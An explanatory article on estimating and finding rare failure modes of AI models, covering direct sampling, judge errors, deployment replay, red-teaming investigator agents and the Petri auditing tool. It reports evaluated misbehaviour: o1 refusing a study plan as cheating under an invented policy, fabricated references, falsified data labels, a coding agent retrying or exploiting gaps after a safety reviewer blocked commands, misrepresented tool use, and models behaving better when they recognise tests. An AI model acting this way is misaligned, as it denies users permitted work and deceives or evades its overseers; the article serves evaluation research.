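# Methods for finding and characterising rare failure modes of trained AI models

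## What counts as a rare failure, and what can be asked about it

A rare failure mode of a trained AI model is a kind of mistake that the model makes so seldom, or on inputs so unusual, that ordinary testing tends to miss it. Developers usually train a model until its average error over many examples is small, but a serious failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand uses barely changes that average. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this kind of training can fail to control "tail events", which are improbable and possibly very harmful behaviours.

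Testing can miss failures in a similar way. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give two reasons why a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) can pass its tests and fail in use. The inputs may change between testing and use. Even if they don't, test sets typically hold only hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

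Suppose an assistant answers one million queries a day on all sorts of subjects and, on rare occasions, states a dangerous drug dose. That volume is modest. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health care, according to OpenAI figures published in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). The dosing error is also plausible. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave three difficult antibiotic-dosing cases to six free assistants in the summer of 2025, and the answers agreed with the literature 63% of the time on average. The hypothetical assistant is much more reliable than that, which makes its failures hard to study.

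### The basic quantities

The *target model* is the model under study, here the assistant. A *failure event* is a precisely defined set of outputs or actions that counts as a failure, such as any answer that states a dose above the patient's maximum safe dose. The *judge*, which applies this definition to each answer, can be a pharmacist, a program with a table of doses, or another model.

A *failure mode* is a group of failures that share a cause or a triggering condition. For example, *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* reports that ChatGPT gave unsafe values for nine of ten questions about the maximum safe dose of a local anaesthetic. Its figures were 2.3 to 6.8 times the safe maximum in the four questions that involved a drug mixture, and at most 2.2 times in the other six. Ten questions prove little, but "overdoses when the drugs are mixed" is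 the kind of pattern we mean by a failure mode, and it is more useful to a developer than the overall count of unsafe answers.

How often a model fails depends on the inputs it receives. The *query distribution* is the assumed probability distribution of those inputs. It is a modelling choice, since last month's traffic, a benchmark, and a program that writes hostile questions each give a different one. Four quantities depend on the query distribution.

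The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that the query produces the failure event when the model's answer is sampled. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because a language model normally picks each token, or word fragment, by a weighted random draw, so the same query can get different answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it "query-risk" in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

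The *failure rate* is the probability that a random query, answered once, produces the failure event. It equals the average elicitation probability over the query distribution.

The *worst-query risk* is the largest elicitation probability among a given number of queries. It never falls as more queries are added, which is why people try to forecast it from small tests.

The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure over a given number of queries, each answered once. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the answers are independent, no failure occurs with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and the aggregate risk is 1 minus that product. For n queries of equal risk p it becomes

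1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at one in a million and a million queries a day, the formula gives a daily risk of about 0.63. The *expected number* of failures per day is n × p = 1. The two are easy to confuse, and Angell and colleagues equate them in a footnote, though the approximation holds only when n × p is well below 1. With an average of one failure a day, a bit more than a third of days have none. If p is one in a hundred million, the daily risk falls to about 1%, but the risk of at least one failure over a year is 97%.

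### Unusual inputs and unlucky outputs

A failure can be rare because few queries trigger it, or because the model seldom gives a bad answer to a common query. In one version of the assistant, the *uniform deployment*, every query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous dose. In another, the *trigger deployment*, 1 query in 10,000 produces a dangerous dose every time, and the others never do.

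| | Uniform deployment | Trigger deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Expected failures per day | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that 10,000 random queries, asked once each, show a failure | 63% | 63% |
| Worst-query risk over a day's traffic | 0.0001 | 1 (all but certainly) |
| Chance that a query which has just failed fails again | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Chance that a query which has just passed fails within 10,000 repeats | 63% | 0 |

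A tester who tries each query only once cannot tell these deployments apart, however many queries she tries. Repeating queries can distinguish them. In the uniform deployment, repeating a harmless-looking query can expose a failure, because each attempt has some chance of producing a bad answer and enough attempts will produce one. In the trigger deployment, a query that passed once will always pass, so the tester needs different queries to find a failure.

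The deployments also differ in whether asking again helps catch a wrong dose. A nurse who gets a wrong dose from the uniform deployment and asks a second time will almost always get a different dose. In the trigger deployment, she will get the same wrong dose again and may well take the agreement as confirmation.

Much of the research isolates one source of rarity, either the inputs or the sampling of outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small models that always choose the highest-scoring token, so every query has an elicitation probability of exactly 0 or 1 and all the rarity comes from the inputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the prompt fixed and looks for rare completions.

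Actual models seem to mix the two. Angell and colleagues put 313 openly harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B took the highest-scoring token at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Judging errors could account for some of the rise, since a judge that wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 10,000 would, over 10,000 samples, flag at least one answer for 63% of safe requests. Still, a jump this large is hard to explain if each request either always breaks a model or never does.

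The inputs matter just as much. The same team had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated elicitation probability of about 1 in 8 million, while the highest estimate among its 25 rewordings was 0.28. The original question's probability is too low to confirm with any practical amount of plain sampling. But if near-synonyms can differ a millionfold, a tester who measures one wording precisely learns little about the others.

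Both effects also appear, in cruder form, in everyday medical use. Hambrick and colleagues also had each investigator give the same cases to one assistant three times, in fresh browser sessions. The highest daily dose exceeded the lowest by 0 to 1000%. Random sampling may not explain all of this variation, because some of these assistants also look things up. The anaesthetic questions look more like the trigger deployment, because few people ask a general assistant about them and those who do mostly get a bad answer.

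### Four tasks

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars faced these problems before today's language models existed. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) reviews methods that treat such a machine as a "black box", which testers can run but not analyse from inside. A simulator feeds the machine a sequence of disturbances, x, such as the movements of a pedestrian. Each sequence has a probability p(x), and a failure is any run that violates a stated safety property. For the assistant, x can stand for the query together with the random draws that determine the answer.

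The survey distinguishes three tasks, the least demanding of which is *falsification*, finding any x that leads to a failure. For this task it covers search by general optimisation, path planning (which builds a failing sequence step by step through the simulator's states) and reinforcement learning (which trains an adversary by reward). For language models the usual counterpart is *red-teaming*, deliberate search by people or models for inputs that make the target model fail. Search is much faster with a graded score that measures how close each attempt comes to failure. In aviation the score can be the distance by which two aircraft miss each other, and for the assistant one might use the stated dose divided by the maximum safe dose. Many failures of language models have no obvious score of this kind. A successful search shows that a failure exists, but not how often users will encounter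 it.

*Most-likely failure analysis* is the search for the failing x with the highest p(x). The same search methods work if the score also increases with p(x), and the result is more useful than an arbitrary counterexample because it could plausibly happen. In language, however, a dangerous dose can be phrased in thousands of ways, each extremely improbable on its own, so the single most likely failing answer may account for only a tiny fraction of the failure rate. It often makes more sense to look for the most likely kind of failure.

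*Failure probability estimation* means estimating the total probability of all failing x, which is the failure rate. Direct sampling works when failures are frequent enough to count, and even a test with no failures puts an upper bound on the rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies probabilities of roughly 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as the range where direct sampling needs too many samples to be practical. In that range, *importance sampling* draws from a distribution in which failures are common and reweights the results to estimate the true rate, while *multilevel splitting* defines a series of increasingly severe levels and multiplies together the larger conditional probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. Other methods alter the target model so that it fails more often, or extrapolate from the riskiest test queries to a larger deployment.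 The same paper notes that an estimate that is too low hides a real failure mode, while one that is too high raises false alarms or sends auditors to the wrong place.

These tasks depend on each other. Corso and colleagues note that importance sampling needs many example failures to learn where failures lie, so an estimate often begins with a search. If the search misses a region of failures, the estimate can miss it too.

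A fourth task is to describe the kinds of failure. This is needed because sampling methods produce example failures without any high-level description of them, as the Stanford thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* notes. Dorman and colleagues similarly distinguish estimating how likely rare events are from exploring what they are like. Suppose that 90 of the assistant's 100 dangerous doses a day are misplaced decimal points in children's prescriptions and the other 10 are unrelated errors. The failure rate is the same as if all 100 were unrelated, but one repair would remove most of the failures. Clustering helps with this task by grouping similar failures. So do methods that look for *slices* (describable subsets of inputs on which the model does worse than elsewhere) and archetypal analysis, which picks out extreme points of a dataset and treats the remaining points as mixtures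 of them.

### What "worst case" can mean

People who ask for a model's worst case may want any of several things. Herrmann, in a University of Edinburgh lecture, defines risk as a combination of an incident's probability and its severity. Much of the confusion comes from considering only one of the two.

In a hypothetical example, the assistant has three failures. The first is recommending a thousandfold overdose of an opioid, with probability 10⁻¹² per query. This is the most severe failure that ordinary traffic can produce, and at a million queries a day it would be expected about once in 2,700 years. The second is recommending three times the safe amount of a common painkiller, with probability 10⁻⁵ per query. This is the most probable of the severe failures, and at the same traffic it would happen about ten times a day. The third is recommending a lethal dose of anything if the query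 contains a particular string of characters. No ordinary user types that string, so the failure has no effect until someone discovers the string and posts it online.

Direct sampling will find the painkiller failure but will almost certainly miss the string and the opioid overdose. Red-teaming might find the string, but it gives little information about how often the painkiller failure occurs. A method that selects extreme points from a collection of answers would rank the opioid overdose first if it were there, but the collection very likely would not contain it. Worst-query risk ranks queries only by their probability of failure, so a query that always yields a dose slightly over the limit counts as worse than one that yields a fatal dose one time in a hundred. One way to account for severity is to include it in the definition of the failure event. The Alignment Research Center reserves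 the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, so only the probability remains to be estimated.

An adversary changes the query distribution, so a failure rate measured on ordinary traffic no longer applies. Wu and Hilton give this as a main reason to care about rare inputs. In the trigger deployment, someone who knows one bad query can raise the failure rate from 0.0001 to 1 by sending only that query. In the uniform deployment, no choice of query helps, and an attacker has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure in 10,000 attempts. A hospital could also raise the failure rate by accident in the trigger deployment, if it adopted a new electronic form that happened to contain the triggering phrase.

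A model may still have failures that a red team didn't find. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the team as a process that produces inputs from its own query distribution, and asking how likely that process was to ever find a failure. This probability may be small but not zero. It is also specific to that team, since attackers with more time or different ideas would have a different query distribution.

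## Specifying the failure and counting it by direct sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to give the target model many random queries, mark each answer as a failure or not, and divide the number of failures by the number of queries. Researchers who build more efficient estimators still check them against such counts. For example, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares 41 of its estimates with directly measured rates. The tester defines the failure event, chooses the query distribution and the judge, then samples, counts the failures and reports the rate with an interval. The choices made before sampling can change the result more than sampling error does.

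### Before the first sample

A definition of the failure event should settle borderline cases in advance. For example, "any answer that states a dose above the patient's maximum safe dose" leaves unclear whether to count an answer that gives a range whose upper end is too high, or an answer to a user who never mentioned the patient's weight. A tester who decides such cases after reading the answers can easily and unintentionally pick the rule that gives the rate she hoped for.

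Reichherzer and colleagues chose a failure that has almost no borderline cases and that a short program can recognise. Their target model writes one line of code that compares two secret tokens, and it fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

Deception is much harder to specify. In the system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model) for o1, OpenAI (2024) described using a language model to monitor for answers in which o1 knowingly gave false information or left out something crucial. The monitor flagged 180 of 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts, a rate OpenAI reported as 0.17%. In 91 of the 180, o1 had invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it. For example, when a user wanted a study plan for a university application, o1 treated writing one as cheating. OpenAI wrote that it doesn't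 consider this deception "per se". In another 43, o1 made something up, typically a reference, and its reasoning showed that it knew. The remaining 46 were flagged for fairly harmless reasons. Counting all 180 gives a rate four times as high as counting only the 43, a much larger difference than the standard error on a count of 180, which is about 7%.

The 0.17% figure is also specific to those synthetic prompts and to o1-preview, the earlier version that wrote the responses. Requests for references may be more or less common among real users. Developers often move further from ordinary use by testing on queries they selected for difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average production traffic (live use).

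Even the distribution of live traffic changes over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions in that period, so the variation may not come from traffic alone. Still, a reported failure rate should come with the source and dates of its queries.

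The choice of judge depends mostly on how long each judgement takes. A pharmacist who needs one minute per answer would take about eight working years to judge a million answers. Large tests therefore use a program where one can detect the failure event, and otherwise another language model, which makes mistakes of its own.

### What a count can establish

Suppose the assistant answers n independent queries and none of the answers is a failure. If the failure rate is p, a test this clean has probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

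(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A test of 3,000 queries with no failures therefore allows a failure rate of up to 0.1%, which at a million queries a day is 1,000 dangerous doses a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the tester would need three million queries without a failure. The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would get through the test without a failure less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test.

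Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this limit when they used their coding test to check whether fine-tuning (further training, here on secure code) had made the insecure comparison rarer. Two thousand attempts per model typically produced no failures from either the original or the fine-tuned version, so the upper bound on the failure rate was 0.15% for both. Telling the two rates apart took a few hundred thousand attempts in total.

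When failures do occur, their number k has a standard error of about √k, provided the failure is rare and the queries are independent. The relative error is then about 1/√k. To know the failure rate p to within 10% (one standard error), the tester needs about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p queries. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is ten million samples, or ten days of the assistant's entire traffic. A relative error of r requires about 1/(p × r²) samples, so a failure ten times rarer requires ten times as many, and halving the error requires four times as many. Researchers therefore look for estimators that need fewer samples and try to extrapolate from small tests.

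The √k rule is inaccurate for small counts. One failure in 100,000 samples gives an estimated rate of 1 in 100,000, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000.

Counting a failure by direct sampling requires knowing which failure to count. Williams and colleagues worked out a similar bound for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and that their automated audit would notice any that occurred at least ten times in the sample. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, they allowed each kind a 0.5% chance of being missed. A kind expected to occur 20 times has about that chance of occurring fewer than ten times. In their sample of roughly 700,000 items, the threshold was therefore 20/700,000, or about 1 in 35,000, which is nearly seven times the 3/n bound for a single failure defined in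 advance. This result depends heavily on the assumption about the audit, and the evidence for that assumption is one fairly common behaviour that the audit caught when the researchers tried it on data from an earlier release.

### Errors by the judge

A judge that seems accurate can still ruin an estimate if the failure is rare. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches 90% of dangerous doses and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers. A million answers then give roughly these counts:

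| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe answer | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only about 8% of the flagged answers are real failures, and the share of answers flagged is 11 times the true failure rate. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of false alarms grows with it.

In principle the tester can subtract them. If the judge catches a share s of failures and wrongly flags a share a of safe answers, the flagged share is f = p × s + (1 − p) × a, and solving for the failure rate gives

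p = (f − a)/(s − a).

With the numbers above, this returns 1 in 10,000. But if the tester believes the false-alarm rate is 0.09% when it is really 0.10%, her estimate doubles. If she believes it is 0.11%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. To get a useful estimate, she would have to know the false-alarm rate far more precisely than anyone is likely to measure it.

Human review works better. A pharmacist can read all 1,090 flagged answers in about 18 hours and keep the 90 real failures, which removes the false alarms without anyone having to know their rate. This leaves the failures that the judge missed. To estimate those, the pharmacist also reads a random sample of unflagged answers and scales up what she finds. If she reads 10,000 of the 998,910, each missed failure in her sample stands for about 100 in the whole set, and the corrected estimate is

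(real failures among the flags + 100 × missed failures in the sample) / 1,000,000.

The estimate is right on average but varies widely from sample to sample. With ten missed failures in the whole set, the sample contains none of them about 90% of the time. If a sample of 10,000 contains no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 300 missed failures, so the pharmacist can only say that the total is between 90 and 390. Lowering that limit to ten would take about 300,000 reviews. It usually takes less work to make the judge flag more answers, since the pharmacist will reject the extra false alarms. If the judge gives a graded score, she can also sample more heavily from answers just below the cut-off and weight the results accordingly.

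A single accuracy figure can't replace this review. OpenAI validated the o1 monitor on a small set of deceptive and honest responses, and it was right on 92% of them. On ordinary prompts, it flagged only 180 of 102,443 responses, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far lower than the 8% error rate in validation. The number of deceptive responses it missed is unknown, and OpenAI describes no check of the 102,263 responses it didn't flag.

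### Many answers from few prompts

The bounds above also assume independent queries. Testers often write a few dozen prompts and sample many answers to each, and those answers don't all count as separate tests.

If a tester samples 100 answers to each of 100 prompts and none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate depends on the deployment. In the uniform deployment, where every query has the same small chance of failing, all 10,000 answers count as separate tests, and the bound is 0.03%. In the trigger deployment, all 100 answers to a prompt have the same outcome, so the tester has run only 100 separate tests, and the bound is 3%.

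Most models probably fall between these two cases. The usual measure of where a model falls is the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is the variance of the elicitation probability across prompts divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 in the uniform deployment and 1 in the trigger deployment. With m answers per prompt, the variance of the estimated failure rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent queries. If ρ is only 0.1 and m is 100, this factor is 10.9. The 10,000 answers estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 920 independent ones would, and the interval should be 3.3 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

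A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate ρ, but she can still bound the failure rate p using the number of prompts, k. A prompt with elicitation probability pᵢ passes all m attempts with probability (1 − pᵢ)^m, which is at most 1 − pᵢ. So k prompts drawn independently from the query distribution all pass with probability at most (1 − p)^k, and the bound 3/k holds however strongly the answers to each prompt are correlated. If there are failures, she can compute the share of attempts that fail on each prompt and estimate the standard error from the spread of those shares. Prompts made by filling in one template are correlated, so each template should count as one draw.

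The Astra card reports a test in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran GPT-6 Astra 10,000 times on a single simulated research project. Astra falsified data labels in 17 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.10% to 0.27% for the rate on that task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra's count is weak evidence about the rate on other tasks, or even on other versions of the same one. In 20,000 further runs with a prompt describing the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing. That puts the rate below 0.015%, so the change of prompt reduced it by a factor of roughly ten or more.

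Testers estimating the failure rate do best to use a new query for each sample. Repeating a query is worthwhile when they want to estimate its elicitation probability.

### A result of 0.0%

Reichherzer and colleagues cite another result from the Astra card, a 0.0% rate of circumventing automatic review, as an example of plain counting. The test concerns Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When Codex tries to run certain commands outside its protected environment, a second model reviews them and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. Each test run starts just after the second model has blocked a command. Codex passes if it stops or finds a safer way, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a gap in the review system.

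GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying, and in 0.3% it exploited a gap. OpenAI reports that Astra made no attempts. That is good evidence of an improvement over Sol, unless the number of runs was tiny. But OpenAI's description of the test doesn't give that number, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's failure rate. With 300 independent runs, the rate could be as high as 1%, and with 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. If the runs share a small set of workplace scenarios, the number of scenarios matters too.

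The definition and the scenarios also affect the result. OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version of the test, in which Astra again made no attempts but Sol's failure rate was 7.3%. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers could guess less about the query distribution if they had real queries before release. Developers already have a close substitute in the conversations users had with the previous model. In December 2025, three members of Williams's team published work on evaluations built from such conversations, and the full method followed in 2026.

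Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a judge with fixed instructions counts the known kinds. The resulting rates are forecasts, and after release the same judge scores live traffic, so anyone with the data can check how accurate they were.

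The team applied this to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after that model's release but before looking at its live results, and made the others retrospectively. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15.

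Replay was also better than OpenAI's older test set of difficult prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. That test set covers only disallowed content such as hate speech. Among the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. With so few cases these success rates are rough, but the gap is large.

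A much cruder forecast, that each GPT-5.4 rate would equal the previous model's rate, was about as accurate overall as replay. Replay had the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Most rates had changed little, which favours a forecast of no change. Developers most need to know about the larger changes, and replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

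The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but live traffic had 35.2, 21 times as many. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations, so any remaining gap between replay and live use had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and the researchers calculate that with a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

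Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using WildChat, they picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and services that the tester can't safely let an untested model touch. OpenAI has another model imitate the tool responses instead. For GPT-6 Astra, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff this way, and its monitor flagged 34 replies for serious misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% intervals on these counts, about 24 to 48 and 57 to 92, don't overlap. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned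 plan. If the tasks are independent, the 3/n bound on the rate of such actions is about 1 in 18,000 if the monitor catches all of them, or about 1 in 9,000 if it catches half.

Replay is still direct sampling and has the same limitations. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which for the dosing assistant would be five failures a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Old conversations also can't contain requests that people will make only after a new model has new abilities.

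### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. OpenAI states in a post that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The effect on a failure count could be large. If a model fails once in 1,000 queries when it believes the situation is real, never fails when it suspects a test, and suspects 99% of test queries, the measured failure rate will be 1 in 100,000. Taking more samples will make this estimate more precise but will not correct the bias.

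Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by showing GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. But recognising a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted. In conventional alignment tests, 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's samples included a statement in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in live traffic.

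Replay may not keep this advantage with newer models. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI compared the two models again on only the tasks where neither showed such awareness, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This is partly reassuring, but the remaining tasks may include some where a model suspected a test without saying so in its reasoning.

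Apollo Research drew a stronger conclusion from its own tests, in which Astra voiced awareness of evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Because of this and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Anthropic reports, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models, that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. The models could have recognised that they were being tested, or the audits could have lacked the situations that lead to such behaviour.

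## Red-teaming by people, models and auditing agents

Red-teaming can find failures too rare for direct sampling, because the attacker chooses each query and can learn from earlier attempts. But this also means that the share of attempts that succeed does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

### The settings of a search

Say a developer wants to find out whether anyone can get the dosing assistant to state a dangerous dose. She chooses an objective, either the failure event itself or a graded score. She picks an attacker, perhaps a pharmacist or another language model, and decides whether the attacker gets only black-box access or also white-box access, which includes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). She also chooses a budget of queries or hours, a judge of which attempts succeeded, and a stopping rule, such as ending at the first success or when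 the budget runs out.

A judge's mistakes matter more in a search than in random sampling. A random sample includes answers that the judge wrongly flags only as often as the model produces them, but a search program rewarded for every flagged answer will drift towards them. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) report in *WeirdChat* that their automated searches often exploited gaps in the judge's instructions. For example, their first judge for encouragement of self-harm flagged advice to put ice on the skin. To close such gaps, a person labelled transcripts that the search had found, and a language model rewrote the instructions wherever the judge and the person disagreed. They repeated this until the judge consistently agreed with the person.

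### Expert teams

People were the first red-teamers, and they have a large advantage in knowing where to look for failures. A pharmacist knows that a maximum dose is harder to work out when two anaesthetics are mixed, so she would ask the model about mixtures within minutes. A random sample of a general assistant's traffic might not contain any such questions.

But people are slow, and at ten minutes a conversation, the pharmacist gets through about 50 in a working day. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* that people have found many surprising behaviours through open-ended conversation with models, but that this is expensive and hard to scale. The pharmacist's results are also hard to reproduce, because another pharmacist would ask different questions and she might ask different ones herself next week.

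### Models that write the attacks

In 2022 Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test queries for another. The basic version of this method needs no training, and researchers still use it. For their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues prompted a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tuned to be helpful without refusing, to write queries designed to draw out instructions for making a given dangerous substance. They took 100,000 independent samples from such a prompt. The tests covered ten chemicals and nine biological substances.

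An attacker of this kind does not learn from its failures, so most of its queries may achieve nothing. However, its queries come from one fixed distribution, so the 3/n rule can give an upper bound on its success rate.

Reinforcement learning improves the attacker by rewarding each success. Li and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit lab Transluce, trained "investigator" models this way. An investigator takes a description of the behaviour being sought, in the simplest case an exact piece of text, and writes a prompt meant to produce it.

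Getting an answer from a prompt is easier than working back from an answer to a prompt, so the researchers collected ordinary prompts, recorded the target model's answers, and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from its answer. The investigator then wrote several prompts for each desired text. The researchers compared pairs of these prompts, computed which one made the target model more likely to produce the text, and trained the investigator to prefer it.

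In some runs, the investigator learned to write mostly prompts with instructions to repeat the desired text. These prompts earn a high reward, but they only show developers that the model can copy.

The collapse follows from the reward. If one trick gets the highest score for every desired text, an attacker that uses nothing else has the highest average, and a second trick earns it nothing. Li and colleagues therefore set out to maximise

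E[log p(y | x)] + β₁H − β₂C.

Here x is the prompt, y is the desired text, and p(y | x) is the probability that the target model produces y. H is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is larger when they are more varied. C is larger when the target model assigns the prompts low probability as text, so subtracting it discourages gibberish. The standard training method forces β₁ and β₂ to be equal, so the researchers couldn't increase the weight on variety without also increasing the weight on fluency.

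Their solution was to train a series of investigators. Each new one gets the reward

log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y),

where q(x | y) is the probability that a mixture of the earlier investigators would write the same prompt, and λ = β₁ − β₂. A prompt that the earlier ones would write one time in ten earns 11.5λ less than an equally effective prompt that they would write one time in a million. After a first round had settled on repetition, the next found prompts that open with a list of topics or a summary and so lead naturally to the desired text.

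On a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the finished investigators had a success rate of 100% against Llama-3.1 8B and 98% against the larger Llama-3.3 70B. They got the model to state chosen falsehoods 85% of the time. The diversity reward makes the series more likely to find a second or third kind of attack, but it cannot guarantee that the series finds every kind. Quality-diversity searches, which keep the best example of each kind they find, address that problem more directly.

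Gradient-guided search needs white-box access. The program computes how changing each token of a prompt would alter the probability of a harmful answer, uses this to pick promising substitutions, tests them, keeps the best, and repeats. The resulting prompts are often gibberish, which Li and colleagues point out is easy to detect and block. Their investigators beat GCG, a well-known gradient-guided method, on the AdvBench requests.

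### Petri

A single prompt can't expose a failure that takes a long task or a conversation to develop. To find such failures, developers now use auditing agents, which are language models that run a whole test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three early agents that helped audit Claude 4. The best-known current tool is Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

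A Petri audit begins with a *seed instruction*, a paragraph in plain language that describes a situation. For the dosing assistant, the instruction could be to play a tired ward doctor who asks for a dose and mentions only later that the patient is a child. The auditor model writes the assistant's standing instructions, plays the doctor, and invents any tools the assistant needs, such as a patient database, and the results they return. If the assistant handles the case well, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. The auditor has 30 turns by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

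A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as deceiving the user or resisting shutdown. The judge picks out relevant quotations before writing its assessment, which Anthropic found made it much less likely to invent details. It also reads every branch of the conversation, including those the auditor abandoned, according to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*. A bad score can therefore come from the auditor's fourth attempt at an exchange that a real doctor would have only once.

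For Petri's first release, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and the same five as judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied for best overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored worst for unprompted deception of users, closely followed by Grok-4 and Kimi K2. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which used 181 seeds and newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best.

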